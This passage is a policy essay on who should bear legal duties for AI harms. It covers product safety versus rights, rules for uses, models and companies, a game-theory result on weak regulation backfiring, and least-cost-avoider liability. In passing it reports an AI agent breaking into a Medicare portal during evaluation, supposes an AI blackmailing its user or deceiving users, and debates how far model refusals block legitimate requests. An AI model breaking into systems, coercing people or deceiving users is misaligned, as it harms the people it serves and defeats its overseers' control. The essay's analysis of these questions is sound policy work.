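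This makes product-safety methods more useful for a short list of severe, well-defined harms than for everything a general-purpose model might do. It does not solve the problem of harms to rights.

### Harms that are not injuries

In *The EU AI Act*, Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit (2025) say the Act combines two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights, and doubt that product safety law can provide the protection that fundamental rights require. Engineers can often agree on how to measure a braking distance, but a technical standard cannot settle in advance whether an employer's use of AI is discriminatory, because that may depend on the employer's reasons and on whether a less harmful method was available.

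Even the person detector raises this problem. Suppose it misses 20% of wheelchair users, who make up 2% of the people it encounters, and 1% of everyone else. It would miss about 1.4% of people overall and pass a test that allowed 2%, although wheelchair users would be 20 times as likely to be missed. A regulator could require separate results for each group, as the AI Act's rules on bias in training data encourage, but someone would still have to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable.

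Other laws cover some of the harms that product safety law leaves out, though not always well. *Embodied AI* (2025) notes that the EU's data protection rule on automated decisions was probably written with software in mind and does not directly address robots. It also finds that British and American employment laws give only limited protection to workers replaced by machines.

Supporters of the product-safety approach can reply that it was never meant to replace these laws, and that checks before sale prevent some violations that courts would otherwise deal with years later. That is a good reason to keep the checks, but a person treated unfairly by an AI system also needs a way to challenge the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act provides part of this by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Machinery law and type approval, which were designed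 for physical parts such as brakes and blades, contain no comparable right.

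## Which layer should carry the legal duty?

Unlike a car, a general-purpose model has no single finished form, so it is less obvious who should be responsible for its harms. Some people would regulate AI users, while others would regulate the settings where harm occurs, the model itself, or the company that develops it. The choice also affects parties the law doesn't regulate, because a developer may do less about safety if it knows that its customers must address the remaining risks.

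### Rules for uses

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), by the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard, describes a model as a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers and cannot harm anyone until someone connects it to a system that acts. Howard therefore wants the law to treat models like other general-purpose tools and punish whoever misuses them. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), a submission on a Californian bill, he adds that the maker of a word processor or web browser can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If the law made toolmakers liable anyway, he argues, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools.

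*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) recommends legislating AI systems rather than models. Howard would regulate high-risk uses, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice. People who connect AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks in advance.

Howard also worries that a law keeping the strongest models inside a few companies would concentrate power. Insiders would have the full model, while everyone else would have a restricted service. Outsiders would have a strong reason to steal the weights, and the companies could become more powerful than governments. Howard expects open models to be safer because many more people could use them to find and counter threats. Whether he is right depends on how much open models help defenders compared with attackers, which varies with the harm. A software company can repair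 a flaw that an open model has found, but a person shown in a fake nude image has no similar remedy once it is circulating.

The claim that developing a model cannot be harmful was easier to defend in 2023 than in 2026, when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal during internal training and evaluation. Howard could answer that giving the agent internet access was already a use. But a law on uses would then have to cover developers' own tests, which would remove much of the difference between regulating use and regulating development.

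In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that training can give a model dangerous tendencies that its users can do little to detect. The user may even be the victim, for instance if an AI system blackmails them.

They also doubt that rules on use are a light burden. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It covered minor decisions as well as final ones, so an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees it. The bill's reach is a better argument against broad definitions than against regulating uses. The AI Act lets providers exempt systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks.

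### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Howard by asking whether a model can be safe or unsafe without a context. Their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI safety is not a model property*, gives the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the linked page, which the model is not given, so it would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails.

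Filtering phishing requests at the model can also block many legitimate emails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people ask a model for a million emails, of which 1,000 are for phishing. A filter that refuses 90% of the phishing requests and 5% of the others would stop 900 phishing emails and 49,950 legitimate ones. A scanner on the recipient's side, which can check the link, might catch the same number of phishing emails while blocking only 0.1% of the legitimate ones, or 999.

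Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons. Much of the information is already public, and the harder steps are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, lists a remedy that fits this argument, requiring online marketplaces to verify who buys certain chemicals and laboratory equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because a criminal is easier to recognise from an account with hundreds of requests than from one request.

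They accept a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so models should refuse to produce it. At first they also listed non-consensual intimate images, but they withdrew that example because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a model to refuse all nudes, but they would not accept one that refused all emails.

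That concession makes the dispute largely about how much legitimate use a restriction would block. If refusing a whole category of requests blocks little, the model may be the best place to intervene, even though it lacks the context to judge each request. In this practical sense, safety is sometimes a model property. The essay also deals mainly with misuse, and its argument applies less well to an agent that breaks into a website without being asked.

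One of its findings also looks out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that using open models to find software vulnerabilities automatically added little risk, but in November 2026 Britain's cybersecurity agency described attackers using cheap open models to exploit known flaws. Repairing those flaws would still stop many attacks, which supports the essay's view that the defence belongs with the target. But as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, the rest of society then pays for defences against products that developers profit from.

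### Rules for the model itself

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, is the best-known early proposal for regulating advanced models at the source. It called for safety standards for developing and deploying them, and for ways to make developers comply, possibly including licences. In a passage that Howard quotes, Anderljung and colleagues reasoned that new capabilities can be unpredictable and hard to understand without intensive testing. A law that applies only once people use the model may therefore come too late. They also expected that sector-specific rules would leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed.

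The best argument for placing the legal duty on model developers is that a fault in a model can spread to every product built on it. If a model reveals private training data when someone phrases a request in a certain way, a thousand applications may inherit the weakness. The developer can repair it once, while the applications' makers may not know it exists.

California's SB 1047 would have turned the proposal into law. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers would have had to submit plans for preventing mass casualties or damage above $500 million and take reasonable care to avoid such harm. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

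The laws that followed require less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, make large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the two are becoming a de facto national standard for catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, that is 0.1% of the budget. But LawAI points out that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, so the law's effect may depend more on how often the state finds violations.

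Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using a property of the model, such as training computation, to decide which developers the law covers. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold but outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming. Measuring training computation also requires awkward choices. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, should the repeated work count twice? If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, should the law cover a new model that uses the design but whose own training falls below the threshold?

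A law could instead apply once a developer finds a dangerous capability, but developers would then have a reason not to look for one.

### Rules for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. Legislators could follow changes in spending more easily than changes in how models work, and start-ups would remain exempt.

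Some writers compare AI companies with banks. A manufacturer's actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI service resembles the financial product because its developer keeps changing and running it.

Some risks also come from the company's conduct rather than any one model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety tests, or a rival might steal the design of its next system. A developer might also combine a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker model that has it, and tests of either model alone would miss the danger. A duty on the company could cover all these cases, as well as the poorly isolated test that led to the Medicare break-in.

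This approach avoids having to define when a modified model counts as a new one. A company could report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and also whenever it made a decision that could substantially raise the risk. An essay in Fortune (2026) similarly recommends a safety management system for AI, with continuous evaluation in real use, because nobody can certify in advance how an AI will use a tool that doesn't exist yet. The new UN rules for automated driving will require carmakers to have a safety management system.

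A developer might try to escape the duty by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one, so three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million could count as a single developer spending $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned by the objection that dangerous capabilities may become cheap enough for companies far below the threshold. They admit they have no very good answer for those companies, though they think the largest developers would still need special supervision.

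Spending is also a poor guide to many of the harms in earlier sections. The makers of nudification apps and forklift detectors spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the most advanced general-purpose AI, so other laws would have to deal with these products.

A law can combine a test for the model with a test for the company. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

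### How a weak rule can backfire

Each of these proposals starts from what the regulated party would do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study how other parties would respond. In the simplest version of their game, a general developer, G, raises a product's safety from zero to β₀. A specialist, D, adapts the product and raises its safety to β₁. The product then earns revenue of rβ₁, so safer products earn more. G receives a share δ of this revenue and D receives the rest. Each party's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, which gives these payoffs:

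U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each party. A regulator may announce a minimum safety level, or floor, for G, D or both. Either party can withdraw if it would lose money, and then both get nothing.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the parties split the revenue equally, so δ = 0.5. Without regulation, each party receives half of the extra revenue from any safety it adds. Each adds 0.25, because any more would cost it more than it would earn. Final safety is 0.50, and each party's payoff is 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

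Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for D alone, which is below the product's existing safety level. G can then invest nothing and leave D to reach the floor. D receives 0.245 in revenue and pays 0.49² = 0.2401, so it stays in business with a payoff of 0.0049. G receives 0.245 at no cost, more than it earned before, and safety falls to 0.49.

A lower floor can reduce safety more. If G invests nothing, its payoff is half the floor. When the floor is above 0.375, that is more than the 0.1875 G gets from investing. With the revenue share fixed at half, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore lowers safety to that floor. A floor of 0.38, for example, reduces safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, G does better by continuing to invest, so the rule changes nothing.

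The table shows what the formulas give for different rules.

| Rule | Safety added by G | Safety added by D | Final safety | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on D | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 1.0 on D | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 on G | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 on G and 1.0 on D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

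A strict floor on D alone does not reduce safety, but it leaves D with no profit, because G invests only enough to keep D from withdrawing. Floors on both D and G achieve the same safety and raise each one's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.25.

Companies can gain from rules that force them to spend more because each pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only half the benefit. Without regulation, both invest too little even for their own good. They could each promise to add 0.5, but D moves last, and once G had invested, D would earn more by adding only 0.25. G knows this and doesn't rely on the promise. The two floors make the promise binding, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device.

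Their Theorem 3.1 covers every version of this one-measure game with quadratic costs in which both parties receive some revenue (0 < δ < 1). In each version, some floor on D alone, set below the unregulated safety level, makes the product less safe. The proof uses a floor just below that level. If G cuts its investment until D only just meets the floor, G loses almost no revenue but saves a substantial cost.

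Not every weak floor backfires. With the same costs and revenue as above, the harmful range runs from 0.45 to 0.50 if the developer receives 20% of the revenue, and from about 0.30 to 0.50 if it receives 80%. The risk is therefore greater when the developer takes most of the revenue.

In Laufer and colleagues' own numerical example, the parties renegotiate the revenue shares after the regulator announces the floor of 0.49. G's share rises to about 88% and each party contributes 0.245 to safety, so total safety still falls to 0.49. They also simulated a developer with three specialists and added performance as a second measure. A floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone reduced safety for two of the three, but adding a floor of 0.8 on the developer prevented this.

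### How far the result applies

The game treats safety as the sum of what both parties contribute, so D can make up for whatever G leaves out. This is partly realistic for the forklift, where an independent brake can compensate for a worse detector. It is less realistic for a model that deceives its users, because a specialist may not be able to detect the deception, let alone correct it. If the product were only as safe as the weaker party's contribution, G would have to invest something, because otherwise D could not meet the safety floor and both would lose their revenue.

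The game also assumes perfect enforcement. If only D had a floor and nobody enforced it, the rule would be useless but would not backfire, because G could no longer count on D to comply. Poor enforcement does more harm when both parties have floors. If G adds the required 0.5 and D ignores its floor, safety reaches only 0.75. D's payoff rises to 0.3125, while G's falls to 0.125, less than it would earn without regulation. This could happen if regulators checked a few large developers carefully and thousands of specialists rarely.

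Shared revenue is perhaps the most restrictive assumption. A developer that charges a flat fee earns nothing extra from a safer product, so in the game it would not invest in safety even without regulation, and regulation could not make it invest less. A developer that publishes its weights for free earns no revenue, so any floor that cost it money would stop it from publishing unless it had other reasons to do so. Howard fears something close to this for open-source developers.

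The revenue also comes from customers, so the companies' payoffs in the game leave out other people the product might injure, such as a pedestrian in a warehouse. Even when both companies gain from regulation, counting those people could justify floors above the ones that suit the companies best.

Contracts might prevent backfiring without a duty on the developer. In the game, the parties can agree on how to share revenue but not on how much safety each will add. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a different game, in which several competing firms build on one provider's model and bear all the costs of safety failures. These firms can pay the provider for extra safety training, so costs that fall on them can lead the provider to do more safety work. A large carmaker can negotiate such terms, but a small software firm usually has to accept the developer's standard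 contract.

The order of moves may also be less clear than in the game. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out that the provider and the downstream firm often create a fine-tuned model together, with the firm contributing data and the provider supplying the original model and the computers for fine-tuning. The provider can then still influence safety after the specialist has started work.

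Laufer and colleagues did not test their game against data, so it cannot show how common backfiring is. But it gives legislators a reason to ask what a developer will stop doing if only its customers have a duty. In the forklift example, the truck maker has a duty under machinery law, but the vision company that trained the original detector has none. The truck maker's standard is demanding, so the game suggests that the main danger is overburdening the truck maker rather than making the truck less safe.

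### The least-cost avoider

Accident law offers another way to choose who should have the duty. Under what lawyers now call the least-cost-avoider principle, liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The liable party has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the compensation it would otherwise expect to pay.

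LawAI shows how difficult it can be to assign the duty to whoever could have prevented an AI harm most cheaply. Suppose an AI system gives plausible but false medical information and a user relies on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious. The company that runs the application could have added a warning, a platform that distributed the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. People may reasonably disagree about which precaution was cheapest, and a court may not have the information to decide.

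The principle still gives some guidance. LawAI suggests that developers and deployers are best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, such as invented facts, because they can build safeguards around the model. The user may be best placed to prevent deliberate misuse. For content that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material, LawAI suggests joint and several liability, which would let the victim claim the full amount from any responsible company. That company could then seek contributions from the others.

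The right layer also depends on how much context someone needs to recognise the harm. A developer can recognise child sexual abuse material without knowing who asked for it, but may need to know the audience to tell misinformation from satire. Developers are therefore better suited to duties covering content like abuse material, while deployers and platforms are better suited to duties covering content like misinformation. Restrictions on chips are even less precise, because the same chips are used for medical research and weapons development.

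Some writers would consider control before cost. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls a layer should be liable for its failures. A downstream company would not be responsible for layers it can't control, even if a document named it as the system's owner. A hospital that rents a model, for example, would not be liable for a fault inside the model. But control and cost can lead to different conclusions about who should be liable, because a deployer with no control over a model may still be able to prevent the harm cheaply by having someone check the model's answers.

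### When one duty is enough

In its simplest form, the least-cost-avoider principle places the duty on one party, whereas the game supports placing duties on two. Much of the difference arises because, in the game, each further improvement by the same party costs more than the last. Reaching a safety level of 1.0 would cost one party acting alone 1.0² = 1.0, while two parties sharing the work equally would pay 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 in total.

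Other safeguards have a roughly fixed cost, and a second one may not be worth buying. In an invented example, a detector supplier can retrain its model for €100 per truck and prevent 90% of the expected harm. The truck maker can add a brake for €150 per truck, which would also prevent 90% on its own. If the brake works independently of the detector, it prevents 90% of the harm that remains after retraining. If it shares the detector's blind spot, it prevents only 10% of that remainder. The table adds the cost of the safeguards to the cost of the remaining harm.

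| Expected harm per truck without safeguards | Retraining only | Brake only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000, independent brake | €200 | €250 | €260 |
| €10,000, independent brake | €1,100 | €1,150 | €350 |
| €10,000, brake with the same blind spot | €1,100 | €1,150 | €1,150 |

If the expected harm is €1,000 per truck, the cheapest rule is a duty on the supplier alone. At €10,000, requiring both safeguards is worthwhile, but only if they fail in different circumstances. With an independent brake, the second duty becomes worthwhile once the expected harm exceeds about €1,670 per truck.

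A single duty works best when one party can prevent nearly all the harm, as OpenAI could have in the Medicare case, or when a second safeguard would mostly repeat the first. It can also be the better choice for less serious harms.

Placing duties on several parties makes more sense when harms are severe, when safeguards fail independently, or when different parties control different causes. It also helps when each party knows only part of the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* cites research on an "accountability horizon", meaning that companies cannot see past the firms they have contracts with. Requiring the brake supplier to prevent injuries does little good if nobody tells the supplier how the truck maker will use the detector's scores, so each party may also need a duty to pass on information.

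A supplier's inability to pay can be another reason to hold more than one company responsible. A small supplier that could be liable for €50 million but has assets of €1 million has less reason to take care than a company that could pay in full, and its victims would go largely uncompensated. Mandatory insurance could solve part of this problem, as could allowing claims against the larger company that chose the supplier.

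Even when several companies each have a legal duty, nobody may be responsible for how their parts work together. In the experiments with teams of AI agents, safety improved when one agent had authority to fix any part of the program. A law can do something similar by letting an injured worker claim against the truck maker for a fault in any part of the truck, and letting the truck maker recover money from a supplier whose detector was at fault. The worker would then not have to work out which company trained the model, changed its weights or set the threshold.
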